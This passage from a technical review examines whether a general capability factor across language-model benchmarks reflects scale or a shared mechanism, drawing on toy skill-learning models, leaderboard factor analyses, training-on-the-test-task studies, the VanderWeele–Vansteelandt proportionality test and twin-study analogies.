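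u_i = c^(p_i)

where c starts at 1 and falls towards 0 during training. With frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1, the network has learned 23% of the rare skill when it has learned 90% of the common one, and 40% of it when it has learned 99% of the common one.

Although the skills compete at every moment, a single number, c, determines the level of all of them, so models trained on the same mixture of data for different lengths of time would have the same ranking on every skill. Competition would lower the correlations between skills, and so weaken the general factor, only if the skills' frequencies in the training data differed between models, for instance because one developer used more code and another more mathematics.

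The Domino model is the extreme case, with no wasted effort and very unequal frequencies. The network learns one skill at a time, and each skill takes the same amount of time. A model that has the fifth skill must have the first four, so scores on tests that draw skills evenly from the sequence correlate almost perfectly, as in the example with odd and even ranks. The skills are far from independent across models, even though they need not share any part of the network.

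The Domino model has the same order of learning as the quantization model, but different timing. The quantization model assumes that learning time is inversely proportional to a unit's frequency, so the avoidable error falls with training length at an exponent of α/(α+1). In the Domino model, the exponent is α. For DeepMind's Chinchilla language models, the original analysis estimated an exponent of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data. If α is 0.34, the quantization model predicts an exponent of 0.25 for training length and the Domino model predicts 0.34. The original data estimate of 0.28 is closer to the quantization model's prediction, but a later reanalysis estimated 0.37, closer to the Domino model's. Liu and colleagues do not claim that the Domino model fully describes how language models scale.

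### A solvable model with independent skills

*An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest mathematical version of independent pathways. The model represents each parity problem as a separate function, or skill, and each input's control bits activate exactly one of them. The strength of skill k is the product of two adjustable numbers, a_k and b_k, which resemble two layers of a network. Growth in each number speeds up growth in the other, so learning starts slowly, accelerates and then levels off.

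If r_k is the fraction of skill k that the model has learned after training time T, r₀ is its starting value, and η is the learning rate, then in simplified units

r_k = 1 / [1 + (1/r₀ − 1) exp(−2η p_k T)]

The equation includes the frequency of skill k but no term for any other skill. Starting from r₀ = 0.01, a model has learned half of the skill when 2ηp_kT reaches about 4.6, so a skill half as frequent takes twice as long. With α = 0.6, the fifth most common skill takes 13 times as long as the most common one.

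The model also gives a scaling law for compute, which Nam and colleagues define as the number of parameters multiplied by training time. Learning n skills requires parameters in proportion to n and training time in proportion to n^(α+1). Compute therefore grows as n^(α+2), and the error falls as compute to the power −α/(α+2).

To test the model, Nam and colleagues trained a two-layer network on one parity problem and used the result to set a single constant. The model then predicted fairly accurately how much training time, data or width a network trained on five such problems would need to learn each one. The result for training time was similar in a transformer. This suggests that real networks can learn skills almost independently even when nothing forces them to use separate neurons. But the problems were unrelated by design, and most of the networks had 1,000 hidden neurons for five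 problems, so there was little reason to expect the skills to compete. Most of the networks were also trained with a form of plain gradient descent, the optimizer under which Liu and colleagues found the least interference.

### Evidence from language models

In language models, there is better evidence for a common order of learning than for discrete units. Michaud and colleagues measured how well language models from the Pythia family predicted about 10 million tokens. The models ranged from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, excluding embedding parameters. On some tokens, the error dropped sharply at one model size. More often it fell over several sizes, which the theory can explain if most tokens need several units. But gradual improvement would also be expected if there were no units. Some of the sharp drops could also be noise, because the comparison used only one training run for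 each model size.

Michaud and colleagues also tried to find the units directly. If two predictions depend on the same unit, similar changes to the parameters should improve both. They used this similarity to group 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well. Many of the groups made sense; one consisted of tokens that continued a numbered sequence. When they ranked the groups by size, the sizes fell off as a power law with an exponent of about −1.24, while the theory predicted −1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is consistent with the theory, but also with many other exponents.

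*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) looks for sudden improvements hidden by a smooth average error curve. It breaks down the change in error by individual example and by direction in parameter space. This helps with tokens that need several skills, because each skill can appear in a different direction. In a small model that learned to add three-digit numbers, grouping examples by their ordinary error curves revealed which digit the model was predicting. Grouping them by direction also revealed the skill of carrying a digit. The method also found interpretable groups in English text. However, Kangaslahti and colleagues place a breakthrough at the point where improvement accelerates most, and even a gradual curve has such a point. The groups are therefore stronger evidence that the skills are distinct than that the model learns them suddenly.

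Amber and the OLMo-2 family learn skills in a similar order, and so do other models trained on different data. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* followed 91 simple tasks, such as changing a word to capitals, translating it or naming a country's capital. Across all 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation in learning order averaged 0.81 and never fell below 0.64. Copying came early, translation later, and multistep reasoning near the end. The snapshots of each model were about 20 billion training tokens apart, which is too far apart to show whether a skill appeared suddenly.

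The same study found that tasks with similar internal representations also had similar learning curves. These similarities predicted how performance on a held-out combination of tasks would develop, explaining on average 68% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model. This suggests that related tasks share some computation, although similar representations alone do not establish it.

A general factor does not require discrete units. In the capacity model, skills improve continuously and still correlate at 0.91. Whether the skills depend on one another matters more, because dependence changes the correlations among models of equal scale.

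### When one skill depends on another

*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) extended the parity problems by making one depend on four others. Each of the four basic problems used its own four bits, and the combined problem was to compute the parity of all sixteen. When training included the basic problems, 27 of 40 networks learned the combined one. When it included only the combined problem, none of the 40 did, even after two billion examples. A network that can already solve the basic problems only has to combine four answers, whereas one trained only on the combined problem has to find all sixteen bits at once.

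Learning one skill makes another possible, which contradicts purely independent pathways. But this does not require a unified mechanism, because each basic skill supports only the combinations that use it. Michaud and colleagues describe the task as fairly contrived and note that developers can train some specialised systems on narrow data. Self-driving car software, for example, does not need to learn from a broad collection of text.

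The researchers also found that logically independent skills can share neurons. They took networks that had learned two unrelated sets of parity problems and removed as many neurons as they could while preserving performance on one set. A little retraining often restored part of the performance on the other. How much the skills overlapped depended heavily on the random starting weights.

*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) gives a more general theory of dependence between units. It assigns each unit a priority of p/κ, where p is the share of examples that need the unit and κ is how hard it is to learn given the units the network already has. For instance, learning to compute x⁸ directly may be hard, but a network that can already square numbers only has to square three times. A rare unit can therefore be learned before a common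 one if the network already has the rare unit's prerequisites.

In one experiment, a network learned 32 tasks, each combining its own parity with one shared by all the tasks. The error on one task fell to an intermediate level when the network learned that task's own parity, and fell again when it learned the shared one. The shared parity is close to a unified mechanism, so a theory of discrete units does not necessarily support separate pathways.

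Minniti and colleagues also trained a small transformer to turn numerals into English number names. They approximated it with a simpler model built from 13 candidate units, which chose the same next word as the transformer 84.7% of the time. They have not yet tested the method on ordinary text or large language models, where skills may develop more gradually.

Two skills that share a prerequisite can correlate even among models of the same scale. Suppose that half of these models have learned a basic unit that both skills require, and that each model with the unit learns each skill with a probability of 50%, independently of the other skill. Then 25% of the models have a given skill and 12.5% have both, compared with the 6.25% expected if the skills were unrelated. The covariance is 0.0625 and each variance is 0.1875, so the correlation is 0.33.

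If 95% of the models have the basic unit, the correlation falls to 0.05, and if all of them have it, the correlation disappears. Like colour vision in the matrix puzzle, a prerequisite that nearly all models have contributes little to the general factor.

Dependence and competition between skills can partly cancel, so a residual correlation near zero would not prove that skills develop independently. A positive correlation could come from many local prerequisites, each affecting a few tests, or from one mechanism that affects them all. The pattern across pairs of tests helps distinguish the two. Local prerequisites should produce clusters of correlated tests, while a single mechanism should produce a positive correlation even between tests with little else in common.

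## What remains after controlling for scale

If scale is the only common cause of the scores, and researchers measure it well, the residual correlations between tests should be close to zero.

Kearns tested this prediction on 4,395 open models, ranging from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. He took their results from a leaderboard that closed in March 2025, dropping 181 of its 4,576 models because their results were incomplete. His tests were 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that its creators limited to tasks on which no language model had yet beaten the average human rater. The tasks include naming the shape that a piece of drawing code produces, detecting sarcasm, and keeping track of objects that people swap.

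### Nineteen tasks and parameter count

Kearns's S-shaped curves for parameter count explained between 12% and 52% of the variance in scores on each task. He then subtracted the curve's prediction from each score and correlated the remainders between tasks. The mean rank correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the correlations for a few pairs of tasks became slightly negative. The largest eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, or from about 62% to 49% of the total variance.

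Three quarters of the average correlation therefore survived. Parameter count would have failed as the only common cause even without this step. If it were the only one, two tasks on which it explained 52% of the variance would correlate at 0.52, and every other pair would correlate less. The observed mean was 0.64. (The comparison is approximate, because it sets rank correlations beside fits to a curve.)

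What remained after controlling for size also helped predict scores. Kearns hid one task at a time and tried to predict its scores, fitting each method to the lowest-scoring 80% of models and testing it on the top 20%. The average squared error was 3.56 using parameter count alone and 1.16 using capabilities he estimated from the other 18 tasks and parameter count. Size alone did worse on all 19 tasks. Near-copies probably account for some of this advantage, since a model's other scores can reveal which base model it came from.

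### Does size account for the dominant factor?

Kearns argues that the general factor Ilić and Gignac found is best explained as a proxy for scale. His evidence comes from his model with five capabilities, which he calls the structured capabilities model. In it, each capability depends on size:

f_i = w_i log n + u_i

Here f_i is a model's level on capability i, n is its parameter count, w_i is the effect of size, and u_i is the part of the capability that size does not explain. Kearns also transforms the scores to straighten their S-shaped relationship with size. Apart from constants, the transformed score is

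log[(score − c) / (1 − score)]

where c is the score from guessing.

Without model size or the transformation, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared and had the highest loading on 15 of the 19 tasks. With both included, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes from the results with size included that the dominant factor is illusory.

However, this comparison changes two things at once, so the table compares the two analyses of transformed scores, which differ only in whether they include size. The first three measures show how closely a model reproduces the observed correlations.

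| Measure | Better if | Without size | With size |
|---|---|---|---|
| χ² | lower | 1,547 | 2,127 |
| RMSEA | lower | 0.062 | 0.068 |
| CFI | higher | 0.984 | 0.978 |
| AIC | lower | 222,038 | 218,743 |
| BIC | lower | 222,703 | 219,439 |
| Shares of the three largest factors | – | 41%, 37%, 14% | 41%, 36%, 14% |

Adding model size hardly changes the factors, so the transformation seems to be what split the dominant one. The transformation keeps the models in the same order on each task, so the tasks are as strongly rank-correlated as before. Kearns also allows the five capabilities to correlate, so a general factor could still be present as a correlation between them.

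AIC and BIC favour the model that includes size. Both fall as the fit improves and rise with each added parameter. AIC is 2d − 2 ln ℓ, where d is the number of estimated parameters and ℓ is the likelihood of the data. Size adds five parameters, one for each capability, which raises AIC by 10. The likelihood improved so much that AIC still fell by 3,295. But almost any variable that predicted the scores well would have lowered AIC, whether or not the general factor was a proxy for it.

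The other measures are worse with size included because the statistical model must then also reproduce the relationship between size and each of the 19 tasks. It has only five coefficients for this, which adds 14 constraints. If size acted only through the five capabilities, χ² should have risen by about 14, but it rose by 580. This figure does not show how serious the misfit is, because even small departures from a model produce a large χ² in a sample of thousands, and near-copies in the sample inflate it further. Still, it does not support the idea that adding size describes the correlations better.

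Size remained closely related to the capabilities after Kearns included it in the analysis, explaining 38%, 55% and 42% of the variance in the three largest capabilities. The first, which mattered most for simple counting and parsing, began to improve at the smallest model sizes. Another, which mattered for sarcasm and common sense, improved later, and a third, which mattered for tasks with many steps, was mostly confined to the largest models. These could be three kinds of ability or only three levels of difficulty, since tests that depend on scale alone can still fall into separate groups if their scores start to rise at different model sizes.

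In the analysis that produced Kearns's dominant factor, size explained 47% of the factor's variance, compared with the roughly 25% that Ilić and Gignac estimated for theirs. Kearns's results support the claim that size contributes a good deal to the general factor, but they leave over half of the variance unexplained. To call the factor a proxy for scale, one must also assume that most of that remainder comes from aspects of scale that parameter count misses.

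### Why 0.48 and 0.47 agree

The linear model of independent pathways appears to support that assumption. If the measure of scale captures half of the variance in effective scale, the model leaves a residual correlation of 0.47, close to the 0.48 that Kearns found.

The figure of one half was only an example, so the agreement is not evidence for independent pathways. Any residual correlation between 0 and 0.64 fits some share, and 0.48 happens to fit a share of 48%. A common pathway in which scale causes 48% of the variance in the shared mechanism would fit Kearns's result equally well, as would a suitable second external cause.

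An independent estimate of the share would make the comparison more informative. Part of it can come from Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, who list the parameters and training tokens of 56 base models (models that developers have not yet trained to follow instructions). They estimate training compute with a standard approximation:

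C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B are almost the same size, but Pythia's developers used 0.3 trillion tokens and Llama's used 15 trillion, so Llama 3 8B had about 58 times as much compute. Its scores closely match those of Llama 2 70B, which has nearly nine times as many parameters but similar compute. Calculated from their list, the logarithm of parameter count accounts for about 74% of the variance in the logarithm of compute. If compute measured effective scale perfectly, using parameter count in its place would leave a residual correlation of 0.32.

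Compute is not a perfect measure either. In the data of Mertens and colleagues, compute varied 1,321-fold between the 5th and 95th percentiles, and the efficiency with which models used it varied 41-fold between the 10th and 90th. If both are roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, their standard deviations are about 0.95 and 0.63 factors of ten. If they are also unrelated, compute accounts for

0.95² / (0.95² + 0.63²) = 0.69

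of the variance in effective scale. Parameter count would then capture about 0.74 × 0.69, or 51%, provided that it is related to effective scale only through compute. This is close to the 48% that Kearns's result requires.

Poor measurement could therefore plausibly produce the whole residual correlation. This estimate is rough because it combines samples that differ from each other and from Kearns's. Because Mertens and colleagues inferred efficiency from benchmark scores, the calculation also does not separate poor measurement from differences in a shared mechanism.

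### Compute within and between families

Comparisons within a model family avoid much of the error in measuring effective scale. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) analysed 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. The first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together about 97%.

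Within each of the twelve model families plotted, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, and the fits explained between 94% and 100% of the variance. Some families have so few models that a good fit is easy to obtain (Llama 2 has only three base model sizes), but the pattern held in all twelve. When a developer changes little besides scale, compute almost determines the general component.

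Families differed much more from one another. A tenfold increase in compute raised the first component by 0.13 in the OPT family and by 0.58 in CodeLlama. At 10²³ operations, the fitted lines give 0.40 for Qwen, 0.12 for Llama 2 and −0.15 for OPT. If an analyst pools the families and controls for compute, Qwen models will therefore tend to do better than their compute predicts, and OPT models worse. Because the first component is an average over all the benchmarks, these differences produce a positive residual correlation between benchmarks.

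Ruan and colleagues convert such differences into equivalent compute, the compute that a model from a reference family would need to perform equally well. Based on the first component alone, a Qwen model with 10²³ operations is equivalent to a Llama 2 model with about 3.5 × 10²³, and an OPT model with 10²³ is equivalent to a Llama 2 model with 0.3 × 10²³. Equivalent compute measures effective scale and works well for forecasting, but using it as a control variable would be circular because Ruan and colleagues calculate it from benchmark scores.

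Later studies have found similarly few dimensions in larger samples. When Kearns left out each of his 19 tasks in turn, the first component never explained less than 73% of the variance in the other 18. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) reports that two dimensions capture the dominant variation in a public table of scores with 84 rows and 133 columns. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gave each of 179 models a single capability number and used it to predict scores on 38 benchmarks:

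score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

In this equation, C_m is the capability of model m (not its compute), D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b determines how steeply scores rise. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions explained 81% of the variance on average.

Some of the prediction errors varied by developer. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues regard this as weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things. Such specialisation lowers the correlation between coding and image tests among models of equal scale, so it cannot explain a positive correlation.

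None of these later results tests the scale account directly. Ho and colleagues deliberately make no assumption about compute, and the two-dimensional table contains only scores. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* proposes adding model size, architecture and training data composition, because its method fails for models whose pattern of scores is unlike any other model's.

### Training on the test task

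Some of the differences between model families come from practice on the kinds of tasks that benchmarks test. A developer can include questions and answers in the training text, or choose the data mixture that gives the best benchmark results. Neither requires training on the test questions themselves. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this "training on the test task" and consider it legitimate, but a serious obstacle to comparing models.

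They tested their 56 base models on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Among models with equal compute, those from after November 2023 scored 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. They then trained every model further on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions before MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems before GSM8K. The differences shrank to about half a point and were no longer statistically significant. Older models gained far more from this training, presumably because newer ones had already had some similar training.

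In a second experiment, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues reproduced the advantage by giving practice to copies of the older models, which then beat the originals by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. This lead also disappeared when they gave all the models further practice.

Much of the newer models' advantage on MMLU was skill with multiple-choice questions. They had no clear lead on ARC and HellaSwag under the standard method, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to the full text of each answer. When the researchers listed the options in the prompt and had the models choose one, newer models led by 12 and 11 points. On MMLU, the lead fell below one point when the researchers removed the list of options. At equal compute, newer models apparently knew little more than older ones but were better at showing what they knew in a multiple-choice format.

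This matters for Kearns's result because all 19 of his tasks were multiple-choice. The leaderboard's software counted the letter with the highest probability as the model's answer, so every model gave an answer. But a model trained on the format could still do better on all 19 tasks than its size would predict. The tasks would then have positive residual correlations even if each depended on a separate circuit for its content. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench Hard and four other benchmarks, and report that the problem extends beyond MMLU and GSM8K.

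Practice is an external cause, but it may act through one skill that many tests require. If so, it would create a common pathway for multiple-choice tests but do little to explain why models that are good at mathematics are also good at programming.

Equal practice also made compute a better predictor of scores. Among models from before November 2023, log compute explained 63% of the variance in MMLU scores before practice and 95% after the models had practised on 64,000 examples. Part of this change came from smaller models that had been guessing. Scores rose above chance only at about 1.3 × 10²² operations before practice, but at about 5.6 × 10²⁰ afterwards. On these tests, much of what looked like efficient use of compute by some model families was preparation. Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 had very different scores at first, with every Pythia model near chance on both tests, but followed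 similar trends after practice.

These conclusions depend on the assumption that practice eventually stops helping, so that equal training brings all models to the same level of preparation. Older models caught up, which is some evidence for this. But weaker models could also learn from practice what other models had already learned through better methods, and the adjustment would then hide real differences in quality.

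Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. After equal practice, different benchmarks ranked the models much more consistently, and the table of scores was essentially of rank one, meaning that each score was approximately the product of one number for the model and one for the benchmark.

Equal practice can strengthen the general factor while weakening the residual correlation. If a model has practised for only one test, its score on that test is higher than its other scores would predict, which lowers the correlations. If it has practised a format that many tests use, its scores on all of those tests are high for its scale, which raises the residual correlation. Equal practice reduces both effects. If scale were the only important difference between models, we would expect the table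 of scores to have rank one after equal practice, but a single shared mechanism would also produce this result.

The gain in consistency does not seem to depend on new information in the practice material. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) used no training data for the task, only reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for certain outputs. Model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics benchmark, disagreed before this step and largely agreed after it. Rankings on two versions of GSM8K agreed both before and after.

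### Release date, data quality and distillation

Release date is correlated with almost everything that developers have improved. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues draw a causal graph in which the date affects compute and the amount of practice, and all three affect the score. Once they had controlled for compute and equalised practice, the date made no detectable difference on MMLU or GSM8K. On these two tests, later models seem to have been better mainly because they had more compute and more practice. Controlling for date but not compute, as Krakauer did, removes an unknown mixture of the effects of compute and practice.

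Data quality is hard to separate from practice on test-like material. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their training data mixtures through extensive trials on benchmarks. A mixture can do well in these trials because its text is cleaner and more informative about every subject, or because its text resembles the tests. Either would raise many scores at equal compute, but only cleaner, more informative text should help with unfamiliar kinds of question.

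In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually larger, model. The smaller model's parameter count and compute do not reflect the larger one's training, so it should do better than its measured scale predicts in every subject the outputs cover. If only some models in a sample are distilled, scores across these subjects will remain positively correlated after controlling for scale, even if no mechanism is common to all the tasks. Adding part of the larger model's compute to the smaller model's would be a reasonable correction, but outsiders rarely know how much of a model's training data came from other models.

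### Better measures of effective scale

To measure effective scale independently of the test scores, researchers could start by counting training tokens as well as parameters, but this may not always help. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, a tenfold increase in parameters went with about 8 percentage points more accuracy, while training tokens and instruction tuning had no statistically significant effect. The best of the 41 models had 13 billion parameters, fewer than half as many as the largest. One task and 41 models are too few to rule out an effect of training data.

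Researchers can also control for performance on a separate task. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) takes models that have had further training on one dataset and measures their performance on it. It then uses this to predict their performance on other datasets, subtracts the prediction from their actual performance, and correlates the remainders. The method needs no information about compute or training data, so it suits models whose developers disclose little. But a shared mechanism would also improve performance on the first dataset, so subtracting the prediction would remove some of the correlation that researchers want to detect, and a result near zero would not count against such a mechanism. If performance on the first dataset is a noisy measure, part of the effect of scale remains, which inflates the correlation.

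The most promising control so far is compute after equal practice. In the sample of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, a regression on compute and release period then explained 98.9% of the variance in MMLU scores and 95.8% in GSM8K scores. The unexplained shares are 1.1% and 4.2%. Even if these remainders were perfectly correlated, they could add at most

√(0.011 × 0.042) ≈ 0.02

to the correlation between the two tests. The share that compute explains is so high partly because compute varied nearly 7,000-fold in this sample, and it would be lower among models closer in scale.

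For these two tests, the result leaves almost no room for a common cause that varies independently of compute. It is still compatible with a shared mechanism whose quality depends almost entirely on compute.

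## Whether causes act through one ability or on each task separately

A new training method could raise a model's scores by improving one ability that every test uses, or by improving the circuit for each test separately. These possibilities predict different patterns of gains, even though the ability can't be observed directly. In *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor*, VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020) used this difference to design a test for researchers who find that a single factor fits a questionnaire and then assume that causes affect the answers only through that factor.

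### The proportionality test

Suppose that every test score depends on one shared ability, G:

X_j = λ_j G + e_j

As before, λ_j is the loading of test j, and the e terms average zero. Let T be a possible cause, such as a method of post-training (further training after the model has learned to predict text). T equals 1 for models that received it and 0 for the others. If T is related to the scores only through G, then

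E[X_j | T] = λ_j E[G | T]

D_j = E[X_j | T = 1] − E[X_j | T = 0] = λ_j (E[G | T = 1] − E[G | T = 0])

D_j is the average difference between the two groups on test j. The last bracket is the same for every test, so the differences must be proportional to the loadings. For example, a test with twice the loading of another should show twice the difference.

This holds even if developers do not choose T at random. Suppose richer developers use the method more often, and their models have a higher G anyway. The differences will then exaggerate the method's effect but still be proportional to the loadings.

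In the invented example below, the gains are in standard deviations of each test.

| | Mathematics | Coding | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Gain from method A | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Gain from A divided by loading | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gain from method B | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Gain from B divided by loading | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0 |

Method A passes, since its gains are what one would expect if it raised the shared ability by 0.5 and did nothing else. Method B fails because it helps coding too much and history too little.

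Method B could still act partly through the shared ability, G. It might raise G by 0.5, and also directly raise coding by 0.24 and lower history by 0.30. Or it might leave G unchanged and improve mathematics and coding separately. Both accounts give the same gains. A failed test therefore rejects a purely common pathway but not a mixed one, and it does not show how much of the effect passed through the shared ability.

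With real data, the gains also vary by chance. If each group contains 200 unrelated models, and scores within a group have a standard deviation of 1, each gain has a standard error of 0.1. Dividing the history gain by its loading of 0.6 increases the standard error to 0.17, so only large departures from proportionality would be convincing.

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt give two versions of the test. One estimates the loadings from at least three tests, assuming that the e terms are mutually independent. The other does not require the loadings, but T must have at least three values, such as no post-training, method A and method B. If both methods acted only through G, B's gain divided by A's would be the same for every test, whatever the loadings, but in the example this ratio is 1 for mathematics, 1.6 for coding and 0 for history.

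VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied both versions of the test to a five-item questionnaire on life satisfaction, which a single factor fits well. In an earlier analysis of a large American survey, more satisfied answers to four of the items were associated with a 15% to 28% lower risk of dying within four years. The fifth item, on whether people would change almost nothing if they could live their lives over, had essentially no association with survival. With data from 12,135 people, the first version gave a test statistic of 57, compared with about 4 expected by chance, and the second gave 142, compared with about 8. The good fit to one factor therefore did not show that life satisfaction was a single cause of survival. They still consider the questionnaire useful as a summary.

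### Why scale alone cannot decide

If scale is the only common cause of the scores, the factor in a factor analysis is scale itself, and each test's loading is the effect of scale on that test. One more unit of scale therefore raises each test's score by that test's loading. The gains are then trivially proportional to the loadings, even if each test has its own circuit.

A useful test needs a second cause, whose effects could follow a different pattern from those of scale. For example, a developer could replace some of the web text in the training data with code. If the circuits are separate, coding scores should improve while history scores stay the same or fall. If the cause acts purely through a common pathway, history scores should change in the same direction as coding scores, in proportion to history's loading on the general factor.

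Some second causes would pass the test even if the circuits were separate. For example, cleaner text in every subject might improve each circuit in about the same proportion as more compute does. Both would then act through effective scale, which the test cannot distinguish from a shared mechanism. A failure is therefore more informative than a pass. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt think repeated passes with many different causes and outcomes would be evidence, but not proof, of a single causal variable. For language models, that variable could still be either a shared mechanism or effective scale.

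A cause that fails the test can also change the general factor as the cause becomes more common. In the example, the loadings imply correlations of 0.72 between mathematics and coding, 0.54 between mathematics and history, and 0.48 between coding and history. Suppose that half of all models, regardless of their ability, receive a treatment that adds one standard deviation to mathematics and coding only. The correlations become 0.78, 0.48 and 0.43. A single factor with new loadings could still reproduce all three exactly, so an analyst with only these three tests would not notice that something besides the shared ability had affected the scores.

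### Common and independent pathways in twin studies

Twin researchers have compared similar causal structures in people since the 1980s, and the names "common pathway" and "independent pathway" come from their work. Identical twins share nearly all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If one twin's vocabulary score predicts the other twin's score on spatial puzzles better in identical pairs than in fraternal pairs, some of the genes that affect vocabulary probably affect spatial skill too. Researchers use many such comparisons to estimate how much genes and environments contribute to the correlations between tests.

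In the independent pathway model, genetic influences A and environmental influences E affect each test directly:

X_j = a_j A + c_j E + s_j

Here s_j contains the influences specific to test j. (Full analyses also separate the environment that twins share from the environment that they do not.) In the common pathway model, genes and environments first combine into one ability, G = aA + cE, so that

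X_j = λ_j G + s_j = λ_j a A + λ_j c E + s_j

In the common pathway model, the effects of genes and of environments on the tests must both be proportional to the tests' loadings. With five tests, this model has six coefficients for the common influences, while the independent pathway model has ten. Researchers prefer the simpler model if it fits about as well.

The common pathway model has fit data on human intelligence fairly well. In 2009 Chizuru Shikishima and colleagues studied Japanese twins' scores for logical deduction, verbal ability and spatial ability, and found that a common pathway model fitted best. In 2014 Matthew Panizzon and colleagues compared several models in middle-aged American men. The best-fitting model had a general factor above narrower abilities, and genes accounted for 86% of the variance in the general factor. But the general factor did not account for all the genetic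 effects on the narrower abilities, which suggests that some genetic effects act through the general factor and others act on the narrower abilities separately.

DNA studies also suggest a mixture of the two. In 2021 Javier de la Fuente and colleagues analysed seven cognitive tests and found that a general genetic factor accounted for about 58% of the genetic variance in them. Some genetic variants were associated with many of the tests, and others mainly with one.

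Other causes of differences in test scores fit a common pathway less well. Average scores rose in many countries during the twentieth century. In 2004, Jelte Wicherts and colleagues examined five datasets on these gains and concluded that changes in the common factors could not fully explain them, because scores on some tests had risen more than the factors predicted and scores on others had risen less. How closely a battery fits a common pathway can therefore depend on the cause.

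The twin results are better evidence for a common pathway than a strong general factor is, because twin studies test a restriction that finding a strong factor does not. But the results do not show what G is. A common pathway model could fit just as well if genes and environments both acted through a general property, such as Jensen's speed of mental operations.

### Six benchmarks and over 4,000 models

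Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) had other aims, but their results in *AI Cartography* allow a similar check on language models. They analysed 4,281 models from the leaderboard that Kearns also used, so the two studies are not independent. The six benchmarks cover general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), graduate-level science (GPQA), difficult mathematics (MATH), a mixture of hard tasks (BIG-Bench Hard), following instructions in ways a program can check (IFEval) and reasoning about long stories (MuSR).

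Their main statistical model is a bifactor model, in which each question depends on a general factor and on one factor specific to its benchmark. The probability that a model answers question j of benchmark k correctly is

σ(a_j θ₀ + d_j θ_k − b_j)

where θ₀ is the model's general factor score, θ_k is its score on the benchmark's own factor, and b_j is the difficulty of the question. The numbers a_j and d_j measure how strongly the question depends on each factor. All seven factors are uncorrelated by assumption. Hardy and colleagues then estimated how each factor depends on the logarithm of parameter count and on the kind of training a model had received.

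This makes the proportionality test easy to state. If the curve σ is ignored, let λ_k be benchmark k's loading on the general factor and μ_k its loading on its own factor. A cause that changes the general factor by γ₀ and the benchmark's own factor by γ_k has an effect on the benchmark, divided by λ_k, of

γ₀ + μ_k γ_k / λ_k

With a pure common pathway, every γ_k is zero and only γ₀ remains.

The first two rows below give Hardy and colleagues' coefficients. The third row combines three of their coefficients, because their labels for instruction tuning and chat models overlap. It compares an instruction-tuned chat model with a model trained only to predict text.

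| Difference between models | General | IFEval | MuSR | MMLU-Pro | MATH | GPQA | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times as many parameters | 1.05 | −0.08 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.05 |
| Instruction tuning | −0.22 | 1.82 | −1.03 | 0.08 | 0.29 | −0.66 | −0.03 |
| Chat model with instruction tuning, against pretrained only | −0.08 | 1.84 | −1.21 | 0.17 | −0.02 | −0.38 | −0.02 |

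Parameter count comes close to passing. It has a large effect on the general factor and little on the benchmark factors, except for MMLU-Pro. (For MuSR, the text of *AI Cartography* describes a small negative effect, while its table gives 0.04.)

The exception is a problem for both a pure common pathway and the simplest version of the scale account. If parameter count measured scale perfectly and scale were the only common cause, the general factor would be scale, and parameter count would have no further effect on MMLU-Pro. Parameters and training data may instead be two external causes with different patterns of effects. The factual recall results in *Towards Fundamental Language Models* suggest that storing facts may depend especially on parameter count.

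Instruction tuning hardly changes the general factor, but it greatly improves instruction following and seems to worsen performance on MuSR. It is therefore very unlikely that causes affect all six benchmarks only through one ability. The improvement on IFEval is not surprising, since instruction tuning trains the behaviour that IFEval measures. Models could still use one mechanism for mathematics, science and coding.

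The effect on MuSR is less interesting because it isn't reliable. Hardy and colleagues suggest that training models to follow instructions may impair more flexible reasoning. But the models labelled as instruction-tuned also used a chat template, which presents each question as part of a conversation. This format could have lowered their scores without any loss of ability.

### How reliable are the slopes?

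Hardy and colleagues could not fit their statistical model to all of the more than 20,000 questions at once, so they fitted it to 500 random selections. For each slope β, they report the reliability

R = β² / (β² + τ²)

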